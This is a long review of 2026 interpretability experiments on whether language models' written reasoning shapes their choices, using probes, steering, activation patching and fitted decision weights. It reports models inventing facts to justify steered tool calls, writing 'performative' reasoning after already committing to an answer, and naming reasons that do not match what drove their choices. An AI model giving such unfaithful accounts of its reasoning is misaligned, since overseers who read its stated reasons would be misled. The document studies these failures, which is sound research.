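An early preference explains both columns. Suppose the model starts with log-odds of 2 in favour of yes, which is a probability of 0.88. Removing the reasoning leaves that preference unchanged, so the answer stays the same. Wrong reasoning that shifts the log-odds by −3 lowers the probability of yes to 0.27, so the answer changes to no. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly". That description fits a revisable preference better than a list of options that has no effect on the answer.

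Two models were exceptions to the average pattern in the sports task. Removing the reasoning changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers, about as many as replacing it with wrong reasoning did. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, removing the reasoning changed 32% of answers, while replacing it changed only 16%. The models sampled their answers, and the questions weren't asked again with the reasoning unedited, so it is hard to say how many of the smaller changes were noise.

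### Steering the answer and what the model then writes

To test whether the probe direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. They raised the steering strength from 2 to 20 in steps of 2, stopping earlier if the output became unreadable. The probe direction changed more answers than random directions did for every model and task. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions had less effect on these larger models. In the smaller models, the share of answers that random directions flipped often levelled off at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

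They then had GPT-5-mini judge whether the reasoning behind each changed answer contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises.

In one pattern, called confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. A steered model described Lionel Messi as a basketball player, which made an implausible sentence about him seem plausible. In the other pattern, called non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

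Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows the model could still reason, since it had to select a falsehood that fitted the answer. But many responses were both false and illogical. In a sample of 200 used to check the judge, it labelled 108 as having both faults, 47 as confabulation alone, 40 as non-entailment alone, and 5 as sound. The 5 labelled sound show that the judge made mistakes, and it repeated its own label in only 81.5% of cases. The share with both faults also grew with steering strength, so some flips at high strengths probably do reflect damaged reasoning.

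The steering continued at every token, including those that state the answer, so it could have pushed the model towards "implausible" only at the end. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the steering changed an early commitment or just biased the final words. Non-entailment therefore doesn't establish that the early preference reaches the answer without passing through the text.

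Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its probes had considerably lower AUCs except on anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Even on that task, steering had a negligible effect compared with steering in random directions. They suspect that such models depend more on their written reasoning, but the method may also be unsuited to this model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because its architecture, which routes each token through only some parts of the network, calls for a different technique.

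### Deciding whether to call a tool

The reasoning models that Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, were often easy to influence. Each had to decide whether to call a software tool or do something else, such as answer directly or ask for missing information. The prompts came from two benchmarks, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Because the model chooses an action, this decision is more like the parcel record than a question about limes.

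Before the first reasoning token, logistic regression probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four pairings. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the AUC dropped noticeably, and by the end it had risen to nearly 1.

The dip could mean that the models became less certain, or only that the probes missed the decision. Each probe examines a single token, while the network can still draw on earlier tokens where the decision was readable. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a single-token probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to multiple-choice questions with 32% accuracy, and a probe that combined many tokens reached 88%.

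The early reading matched the reading at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. The correct action in When2Call is a tool call in about 57% of cases, so two unrelated readings with that same split would agree only about 51% of the time. In up to a fifth of decisions, the early and final readings differed, because either the probe was wrong or the decision changed while the model was reasoning.

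To steer the model, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the difference of means at the last prompt token, then added or subtracted it while the model processed the prompt and wrote its output. Each flip rate in the table comes from 100 new prompts. The low, medium and high strengths are 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, which needed 10, 20 and 30 because its activations are larger.

| Model and benchmark | Steered towards | Low | Medium | High |
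|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | No tool | 10% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Tool | 16% | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | No tool | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Tool | 11% | 32% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | No tool | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Tool | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | No tool | 9% | 27% | 58% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Tool | 29% | 52% | 79% |

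A control experiment steered with a direction from an unrelated set of true-or-false logic questions, scaled to a similar size, and changed 0% of the decisions. This makes a general breakdown unlikely and suggests that decisions rarely changed by chance. It doesn't show how the models respond to arbitrary disturbances, because the control used a single meaningful direction rather than a fresh random one for each case.

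A decision that a probe can read isn't always easy to change. For GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, the probe's AUC was above 0.9, yet tripling the steering strength barely changed how often the model switched away from using tools.

Steering had less effect when Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest push towards a tool changed 29% of decisions without reasoning and 62% with it. This difference suggests that steering did more than replace a decision the model had already made. Part of its influence probably passed through the reasoning text, or built up because the researchers steered many more tokens.

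### Text that justifies the changed decision

One user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available function set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play songs. When steered towards a tool call, it again wrote in its reasoning that the function didn't match the request, but added that no other function was available and set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare steered responses with the originals. On When2Call, both judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering moved Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it.

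Steering away from tools had a different effect on the text. Of the 27 changes on which the judges agreed, 18 involved much longer hesitation and none involved invented support. For example, when asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the model searched for one without steering. With steering, it expressed doubt about whether it needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more details.

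The difference may come partly from the task. A model that calls a tool without the necessary information has to make something up, whereas it needs only a doubt to avoid a call. Steering may have made the model treat missing details as known, which could then have led it to call the tool. The invented facts therefore don't prove that the model first chose the tool and then looked for a justification.

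The decisions that steering failed to change also tended to need less reasoning. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-4B towards tools on When2Call, the decisions that changed had originally taken an average of 420 reasoning tokens, compared with 158 for those that didn't. This suggests that clear cases are harder to overturn, much as false steps in the text did less damage on easy questions.

### Asking a second model to read the activations

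A probe needs many labelled examples. In the car-wash experiment, Jo avoided this by querying a ready-made second model, called an activation oracle. From activations just before the answer appeared, the oracle read "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%). It gave that answer for 17% of the activations from unrelated prompts, so the result wasn't simply a bias toward "walk".

Most of Jo's readings come from after the model had begun to write. Before it had written anything, the oracle read "walk" in 6 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk". A difference this large from the 17% baseline would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence for a preference before writing is therefore much weaker than it appears from the 68%.

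Another weakness of the later readings is that the oracle could have been repeating a nearby word, since the model's text usually mentioned both walking and driving close to the point Jo examined. It probably wasn't just doing this, because where both words appeared nearby, it read "walk" 52 times and "drive" 20 times.

The results also depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question. At the point where the model was already stating "walk", the oracle was right in 2 of 16 runs when Jo asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 when Jo asked whether it would say walk or drive. For the parcel record, an experimenter would likewise have to name the options, which is difficult if the model hasn't invented them yet.

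### Does the probe read the choice or the complaint?

Even if a probe at the last prompt token predicted every choice correctly, the model might not have chosen yet. The activations there depend only on the prompt, so they are the same every time the model handles the same complaint. If sampling produces a refund in 64% of those runs, no probe at this token can predict more than 64% of them correctly. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the choice even if the model does all its comparing in text, so a probe could predict the choice before the model has computed it.

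A successful linear probe shows that the information is available in a simple form. Han and colleagues found a task where it apparently wasn't. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of their synthetic reasoning puzzles after writing out its reasoning. Their probe, applied at the end of the prompt, identified the eventual answer in 17.8% of cases, where chance was 18.0%. The prompt almost completely determined the answers, but the model seems to have needed to write out its reasoning to find them.

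Even when the information is available, it may describe the case rather than the choice. If complaints containing "shattered" usually lead to a refund, a probe can predict the refund by detecting the word. Cox and colleagues found something similar when they converted their directions into words. The anachronism direction, for example, corresponded to "impossible" rather than to an answer label. They regard such a concept as the pre-committed answer if it is enough to determine what the model will say. But a model should also represent a concept like "the parcel is damaged" before it compares a refund with a replacement.

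At a minimum, a probe needs to be compared with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats both such a classifier and always guessing the most common outcome. The text classifier has to learn from the same labels as the probe, including the model's mistakes, because the prompt's wording can predict those too.

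In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, the probe's AUC was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier based on word counts. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976. The probe's score stayed close to the text classifier's for at least three quarters of the reasoning, so the decision seems to have formed late.

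Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately. A probe on this version scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt, while the text classifier scored 0.621. This confirms that a probe can detect a decision when one is present, though here the decision was also the next token.

In Mendi and Bent's dataset, moments that called for speaking came from specially written scenarios, while many silent ones came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could also score well, then, by telling the two sources apart without detecting any decision. When they compared cases within the same type of scenario, the early AUC fell close to the text baseline. But a modest early signal remained on full conversations, so they don't claim that the decision always forms late.

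The same concern applies to the tool-call results. Esakkiraja and colleagues compare probes across layers and positions but not with a text classifier. Some When2Call prompts contain no tools, which makes it easy to predict that the model won't call one. For BFCL, they combined a collection of prompts whose tools fit the request with one whose tools don't. A classifier could predict many decisions just by recognising which collection a prompt came from. The probes may well detect more than that, but the published AUCs don't show how much more.

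Even if the probe outperformed a word counter, that would still not prove that the model had decided, because the probe could be reading how the model represents the complaint. A network can represent "it arrived in more pieces than I ordered" as damage, while a word counter may miss it. A stricter baseline would train the same kind of probe on a different model's activations for the same prompts, but these experiments don't include one. If that probe predicted the refund just as well, the original probe would have found nothing specific to the model that made the choice.

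Repeated runs of one prompt provide another test, but only after the model starts writing, because the activations can't differ before then. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on pairs of answers to the same question that ended in different options. The probe matched each answer to its own option 54% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the model was wrong, the probe picked the correct option in 69.7% of cases and the model's actual choice in 17.4%. Although it was trained to predict the model's choices, it had mostly learned which answer was right. The anachronism probes did the opposite, so researchers have to check each probe separately.

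### Steering only the beginning

Unlike probing, steering can show that activations influence the choice, but both main experiments steered throughout the output. To test whether a choice exists before the list, an experimenter should steer only at the last prompt token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) suggests this is practical. Across the models and behaviours it tested, steering briefly at the start, often at a single token, kept much of the effect of steering throughout.

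Even then, the altered activations could first change the list, and the list could change the choice. Let L be the list the model writes normally and L_s the list it writes after brief steering. The experimenter can separate the two routes by combining lists and activations:

- Steer the last prompt token, insert the original list L, and let the model choose. A change in the choice must come by a route outside the words of the list.
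- Leave the activations alone, insert L_s, and let the model choose. A change must come from the list.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model normally chooses a refund with probability 0.64. If steering the activations while keeping the original list lowers this to 0.30, but using the list written under steering with normal activations lowers it only to 0.60, most of the influence bypasses the text. The reverse pattern would mean that the early state affects the choice mainly by shaping what the model writes. The experiment would also need random steering directions as a control for both routes.

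### From two answers to a list of options

These methods suit decisions with two outcomes that the researchers know in advance. A difference of means gives one direction, from "no" to "yes". With four supplied options, researchers need several directions, such as refund against the rest and replacement against the rest. Steering away from a refund doesn't determine which other option the model will favor, so an experimenter should record the probabilities of all four.

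Results from two-option tasks may also overstate how often a choice can be read early. Han and colleagues tested a probe at the end of four-option academic questions, and its accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 25% for chance. When they added an artificial signal for the answer to the same activations, the probe recovered it in every case, and in 88.2% of cases when the signal was a tenth as strong. The probe could therefore detect some answer signals, but the network may encode its own answer in a form the probe couldn't detect.

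Labeling is also harder when the model writes its own options. The experimenter has to decide whether "partial refund" belongs with "refund", and an option that appears in only three records gives too few examples to train on. Grouping rare options as "other" can provide enough examples to train the probe, but it may combine choices that the network represents differently.

A probe at this point may also detect the upcoming first option rather than the final choice, especially if the model usually lists its eventual choice first. The experimenter can test the probe separately on records where the two differ, such as one where the list begins with "replace" but the model chooses a refund. If the probe predicts "replace" in those records, it is detecting the first option rather than the final choice.

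## Tracking and replacing internal states while options are being written

A probe at the end of the prompt detects a preference before the list is written, so it can't show whether the list later strengthens, weakens or reverses that preference. To find out, an experimenter has to track the activations as the model writes, then change those for a single line and see whether the choice changes. Most of the tracking experiments give the model its options instead of having it write them. The clearest causal result comes from steps the models wrote themselves, but the task had no options to choose between.

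### Comparing activations, forced answers and text

*Reasoning Theater* compares three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B from the same partial text. The first is a probe that combines the activations of all the tokens so far and returns a probability for each answer. The second forces the model to choose an answer early. The third is a text monitor, a separate model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that reads the partial reasoning and names the answer that reasoning is heading for, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't yet favour one.

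Each question comes with four options. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced choice predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three predicted the answer much less well at first and improved gradually.

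The researchers measured how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the course of the text. The table gives the average difference between the two slopes, and a value near 0 means the methods improved at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe v monitor | Forced choice v monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
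| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them to GPQA without retraining them, so the probes could have missed some early answers on GPQA. But the forced choices, which need no training, show the same pattern.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident internally but keeps writing as though it were undecided. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant. Right after the prompt, the probe gave one answer a probability above 90%. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. This strongly suggests that listing the options did not affect the model's answer.

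On a question about Python, however, the probe's confidence in a wrong answer rose to 90% as the model first went through the options. After the model wrote about a difference between Python 2 and Python 3 at step 38, both the text and the probe switched to the correct answer.

The first pattern is common on MMLU, but most responses don't follow it. The probe stayed at 90% or more throughout in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses (41%) and 124 of 514 GPT-OSS responses (24%).

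The comparison also depends on the monitor's instructions, which are to treat text that lists or explains options as neutral evidence and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leans one way. These instructions are sensible because mentioning an option is not the same as preferring it. But the monitor must then fall behind the probe whenever a model works through its options in neutral terms, even if the model is using that text to decide. The same instructions applied to both sets of questions, so they are unlikely to explain the whole contrast between MMLU and GPQA.

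In a decision record, nearly everything before the choice is a list of options. A monitor with these instructions might reply "N/A" until the choice field, so the gap between it and the probe would be weak evidence of whether the list mattered. How the probe's reading changes as the model writes would be more useful. If the reading for "refund" is high before the first option and stays flat through all four lines, the list probably added little. If it rises or switches along the way, the list may have contributed.

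### Backtracking and stopping early

The researchers also had Gemini label the places where a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 did one of these in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in other responses. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. A model that writes "wait" is therefore more likely to be uncertain internally, at least over the response as a whole.

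*Reasoning Theater* says these changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. But the published rates imply that about 15% of DeepSeek-R1's changes of course on MMLU came from responses in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout.

The evidence on timing is weaker still. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as in other ten-step stretches, but this did not hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the change in the text sometimes seemed to come before the shift in the probe's reading, and the results changed substantially when the researchers changed the window or the size of shift they counted. A remark in the parcel record such as "on second thoughts, a replacement is better" would be some evidence that the choice had been open, but it wouldn't show when the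 preference changed.

A program can also use an accurate probe to decide when to stop the model. When DeepSeek-R1 was stopped on MMLU once the probe reached 95% confidence, and the probe's answer was used, 97% of the original accuracy was kept and 68% of the tokens were saved. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The paper's summary gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA "with similar accuracy", so the savings depend on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. As when Datta and colleagues stopped their models early, much of the later text was unnecessary, though less of it on GPQA than on MMLU.

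### Scoring options as the model reads them

Probes on DeepSeek-R1 could predict the final answer better than chance while the model was still reading the question. One possible explanation is that the model evaluates each supplied option as it reads it. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports that in three model families, a direction in the activations corresponds to how correct the model takes each answer choice to be. This signal appears in the last few tokens of the choice and at the delimiter that separates it from the next.

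When the researchers steered the models with this direction, the models invented reasoning to support whichever answer the steering favoured. So the signal can influence both the answer and its apparent justification. The study found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that require step-by-step mathematics.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also found signals about each option's correctness at the line breaks between options, and found that the position of the winning option becomes readable immediately after the last option. If both findings are right, a model may score four supplied options while reading the prompt and pick a winner before it writes anything. A comparison it writes afterward could repeat one it had already made.

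The timing would change if the model wrote the options itself, because a score for "replace" could form only after the model had written that line. By the time it reached the choice field, the model could draw on four such scores. The list would have helped decide the choice by giving the model four candidates to evaluate, even if no sentence in the list compared them.

The comments in the parcel record make the score at the line break harder to interpret, because each comment comes between the option's name and the line break. The score could reflect the comment, or only the name and the complaint. An experimenter could measure the score at the colon after "Replace" and again at the end of the line. If changing "takes another week" to "arrives tomorrow" moved the second score in the expected direction, the comment would have affected it.

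The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that such scores can't be the whole mechanism. If a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't score the first option for correctness at the end of that option, because the answer depends on the second. It also can't score options this way when they come before the question, because it can't use the question while it processes them.

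The post tests this with three pairings of a Llama 3 model and a simple task, all with accuracy above 90% whichever came first. Nearly the same attention heads, the parts of the network that draw information from earlier tokens, contributed most directly to the correct answer in both formats. Since a per-option score was impossible in one format, the post infers that the models mainly use some other mechanism in both. This is suggestive, but the post acknowledges that the same heads could carry a score in one format and different information in the other.

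The steering result and this argument can both be correct if the scores influence the choice but don't determine it alone. That seems likely for customer complaints, where how good an option is often depends on the others. For example, escalating a complaint makes sense mainly when the shop has no good remedy of its own, and an option written later in the list may be such a remedy.

### Replacing the activations of one written step

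Activation patching tests whether the model uses the activations of a particular piece of text by replacing them with activations from another run and leaving everything else unchanged. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane designed a version in which each replacement should lead to one specific new answer.

Their tasks are chains of lookups among made-up names. As an invented example, a prompt might state that Blick's teacher is Grunkum and that Grunkum's friend is Tavo, and ask for the friend of Blick's teacher. The model writes "Step 1: Grunkum", "Step 2: Tavo" and "Answer: Tavo". The prompt also states that Mirp's friend is Selk, which the question doesn't need. Testing the first step works as follows:

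1. Change one fact in a copy of the prompt, so that Blick's teacher is Mirp, and let the model write "Step 1: Mirp".
2. Save the activations for "Mirp" in that step at one layer.
3. Go back to the original prompt and the original text up to "Step 1: Grunkum", and replace the activations for "Grunkum" at that layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it answers "Selk".

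The prompt and the written step still contain "Grunkum", so if the model answers "Selk", it has used the content of the replaced activations. Merely disturbing the activations would rarely produce that particular name.

The researchers wrote 250 problems with two to six lookups and kept the runs in which the model gave the correct answer in the right format.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
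| Usable runs | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
| Predicted answer after replacing the step's activations | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Predicted answer after editing the step's text | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Activation result by number of lookups | 75–79% throughout | 68.4% with two, 29.7% with six |

For Qwen3-4B, putting the same activations at a random place in the text produced the predicted answer in only 11.3% of cases. Replacing the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt and letting the model write all its steps again produced that answer in 83% of cases. The written step had nearly as much influence as the fact it came from. Patching activations after the model had answered changed nothing, as expected.

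The 76.9% comes from patching at layer 8 of 36. By layer 20, patching no longer had an effect, probably because information from the step had already reached later tokens at earlier layers. An experimenter who tested only a late layer would wrongly conclude that the written step had no influence.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take the higher rate for text editing as a sign that editing overstates how much the model uses its steps. The gap between the methods was 20.2 percentage points with two lookups and 6.6 with six. But an edit also removes "Grunkum" everywhere, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves it in the layers below, where it can still influence later tokens. The predicted answer was slightly more common after patching at layer 4 (78.3%), which fits this explanation. Part of the gap may therefore arise because patching understates the step's influence.

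The smaller model's decline from 68.4% to 29.7% also has more than one explanation. The researchers conclude that its written steps become narration as the problems get longer. But the rate after text editing was only 9 to 19 points higher at each length, so it must have fallen too, from at least 77% with two lookups to at most about 49% with six. Even when the changed name was visible in the text, the small model often failed to reach the predicted answer on long problems. It may have used the new name correctly and then made a mistake in one of the remaining lookups, which the test counts as a failure just as it does when the model ignores the step.

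### When patching finds little use of the text

Qwen3-4B also appears in Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, where it seems to make no use of the reasoning text at all. They compared a prompt that included reasoning with one that didn't. At each layer, they replaced the activations of the reasoning tokens with activations from the prompt without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a given answer fell. They then did the same at random tokens outside the reasoning. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) compares the two falls:

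CMI = (D_reasoning − D_random) ÷ (D_reasoning + D_random),

with negative values, and cases where both falls are tiny, set to zero. If replacing the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and replacing random tokens lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, Qwen3-4B's average score for reliance on the text was 0.0000 and Qwen3-8B's was 0.0014. The highest average among eleven models was 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was trained specifically to reason, scored 0.082, while the much larger Phi-4 scored 0.0065. Size alone evidently didn't make models rely more on the text.

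These results contradict the 76.9% less directly than they seem to. In the lookup task, Qwen3-4B had written the steps itself and needed them. In the StrategyQA test, the researchers used only 20 prompts, with reasoning made up of facts and sub-questions copied from the dataset. They also averaged over all layers, although a model may use the text at only a few. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low index at one layer doesn't necessarily mean the model bypassed the text, because the model may have moved the information to other tokens at an earlier layer.

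Their near-zero scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, are even harder to interpret. For these questions, the prompt with "reasoning" contained only the sentence "Let's think step by step" and then the answer, so there was no reasoning to use and a low score is unsurprising. The StrategyQA table also gives identical values in every column for two models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, which suggests a copying error.

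On 20 grade-school word problems, the index for another model, DialoGPT-large, ranged from 0 on five problems to 0.868 on one. It tended to be higher on problems that required longer calculations. This agrees with the contrast between MMLU and GPQA, but 20 problems are too few to establish this trend.

### Moving a written step into an immediate answer

Patching can also run the other way, moving activations from written reasoning into a forced choice. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did this with 1,319 grade-school word problems. They let a model reason in text and saved its activations. They then told it to answer the same problem immediately and replaced the activations at the last prompt token with those from a single token of the reasoning.

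Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered immediately and 84.6% when it reasoned first. At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, including most of those the model had got wrong after reasoning. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure was 99.7%.

The researchers got this result by trying every reasoning token at about half the layers, or close to 3,000 patches per problem. In a control on 100 problems, they replaced each of about 65,000 successful patches with a random vector of the same length. Of these random vectors, 20.7% still led to the correct answer, or about 135 per problem on average. The control supports the claim that the content of a patch usually matters, but it also shows that one success among thousands of attempts is weak evidence that the solution was present somewhere.

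When a patch made Llama write out full reasoning, its answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final answer, which was little better than without a patch. A single state therefore seldom supplied a finished answer and more often started the model on a productive line of reasoning.

For Llama, patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded most often, at 33.6%, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. But when the model had fewer than 25 tokens to answer, the last quarter contained successful patches for the most problems. We would expect this if the early text set up the problem and the later text came closer to the result. It doesn't fit well with an answer that was ready from the start.

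*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), a follow-up on 25 tasks, found that an average of 17% of Llama's reasoning states and 28% of Qwen's led to the correct answer. For each question, the researchers combined the successful and unsuccessful states into a direction and turned the last prompt token's activations towards it. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% with ordinary reasoning, and the model wrote only about 19 tokens per question. Using one averaged direction for each task gave no improvement.

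The model thus didn't need the full written chain once it had the right internal state. But the researchers obtained that state by having the model write the chain, then using the correct answers to sort its activations. The result doesn't show that the model could have found the state without the written chain or the correct answers.

An experimenter could adapt this test to the parcel record by taking the activations at the end of the line about replacement and inserting them into a run where the model must choose before writing a list. If the choice changed to "replace", those activations would contain enough information to change the decision. Testing whether the model normally uses that information would require a patch inside the complete record.

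### From lookups to judgements

Together, these experiments suggest that written steps help produce the answer when the model can't easily reach it without them. The lookup result is the best evidence, because replacing a step led to the specific answer the researchers had predicted. On GPQA, the probe's accuracy rose as the model wrote more, and in the word problems a finished answer became easier to recover late in the reasoning. The strongest signs that the text doesn't affect the answer come from recall questions with supplied options.

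Comments about options may not behave like lookups. The made-up names in the lookups prevent the model from recalling the answer from training, whereas refunds and replacements are stock responses it could have learned there. Each lookup also needs the name from the one before, but the model can write about escalation without using anything from the line about replacement. It may therefore rely on one comment and ignore another.

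A lookup also has a single correct continuation, whereas no fixed rule turns the comments in the parcel record into a choice. To test one of those comments, an experimenter could write two complaints that differ only in the delivery time of a new parcel, let the model write a list for each, and copy the activations for "tomorrow" over those for "another week". If the model uses the comment to choose, this patch should make replacement more likely, but would not necessarily switch the choice. The experimenter would also need to apply the same patch at an irrelevant word as a control.

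Adding a fixed rule to the prompt, such as "choose the fastest remedy", would make an exact prediction possible again. If a refund takes three days and a replacement takes seven, overwriting the activations for "seven days" in the model's list with those for "one day" should make it choose replacement, unless it goes back to the delivery time in the complaint. This would show whether the model relies on the prompt or its own list. But the rule would also turn the judgement into another lookup, and a model that follows its list under such a rule might still ignore the list when weighing speed against cost.

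## Comparing stated reasons with the model's other choices

Patching requires access to a model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. But the company has many of the model's past decisions, and it can compare them with the model's stated reasons without editing the list. If the model keeps giving speed as its reason in the parcel records, but its choices follow cost across hundreds of complaints, the stated reason is probably wrong.

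### Inferring what a model weighs

Suppose a model chooses between a refund and a replacement, and each has a rating of low, medium or high for speed and for cheapness. The numbers here are invented. When the refund is one level faster and equally cheap, the model chooses it 73% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) = 1.0, so one level of speed is worth 1.0. When the refund is one level faster but one level less cheap, the model chooses it 62% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.5. The lost level of cheapness therefore cost 0.5, and

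log-odds of refund = 1.0 × (its lead in speed) + 0.5 × (its lead in cheapness).

In a new case, the refund is one level faster and one level cheaper. Speed contributes 1.0 and cheapness 0.5, so the formula gives the refund a probability of 0.82. If the model chooses the refund and names cheapness as the most important attribute, its stated reason doesn't match its other choices, which give more weight to speed.

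Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, applied this method to choices between two drugs, two public policies or two software products. Each option had four graded attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither option was at least as good as the other on all four. The model replied with its choice and then the attribute it said mattered most, in one line such as "A. Safety." The researchers tested four models, each at two settings, one with more reasoning. For each setting and type of choice, they fitted the weights to 4,800 answers and tested them on 1,200 answers to new problems.

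| Measure | Drugs | Policy | Software | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula predicts the model's choice | 77.9% | 83.2% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Attribute the model names matches the driver | 57.4% | 69.7% | 55.9% | 61.0% |
| Attribute from a separate scoring request matches the driver | 63.3% | 66.7% | 54.1% | 61.3% |

The choices were fairly systematic. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted only 69.2% of them, so the models had priorities that the fitted weights captured. The stated reasons weren't arbitrary either. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of answers.

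The 61% match rate makes the reasons look worse than they are. The driver is the attribute that most favours the option the formula predicts. When the model chooses the other option, a sensible reason will favour that option, so it can't match the driver. If no reasons matched in those cases, then 0.610 ÷ 0.804 = 76% matched when the model chose the predicted option. But many of these matches could be due to chance, because an option often had only one or two attributes in its favour. If the levels were drawn evenly, naming one of those attributes at random would match the driver roughly 60% of the time or more.

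Many mismatches also came from cases where two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. Freedman and Toni compared the attribute the model stated with the one that most favoured its actual choice. These differed 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The mismatches in the latter group are harder to explain, because one attribute clearly dominated.

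For the separate scoring request, the researchers gave the same model the two options in a fresh prompt and asked how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. These scores identified the attribute that drove the choice about as often as the model's own explanation did. We would expect this if a model produces its reason by evaluating the options again, with no special knowledge of how it chose.

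Reasoning first may help models name the driver of their choices. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B named it more often in their reasoning setting in all three themes. Ministral-3-14B named it less often in its reasoning setting in all three, but its two settings were separately trained versions of the model, and the reasoning version's choices were also harder to predict.

To check which attribute mattered more, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the stated attribute and the inferred driver differed, and removed each from the prompt in turn. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated attribute. Some of these changes must be noise, because two answers to the same problem in the main experiment disagreed about 27% of the time across repeats and changes of order. The stated attribute may therefore have had little effect in these cases,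 but it is hard to tell how little because the unchanged prompts weren't asked again for comparison.

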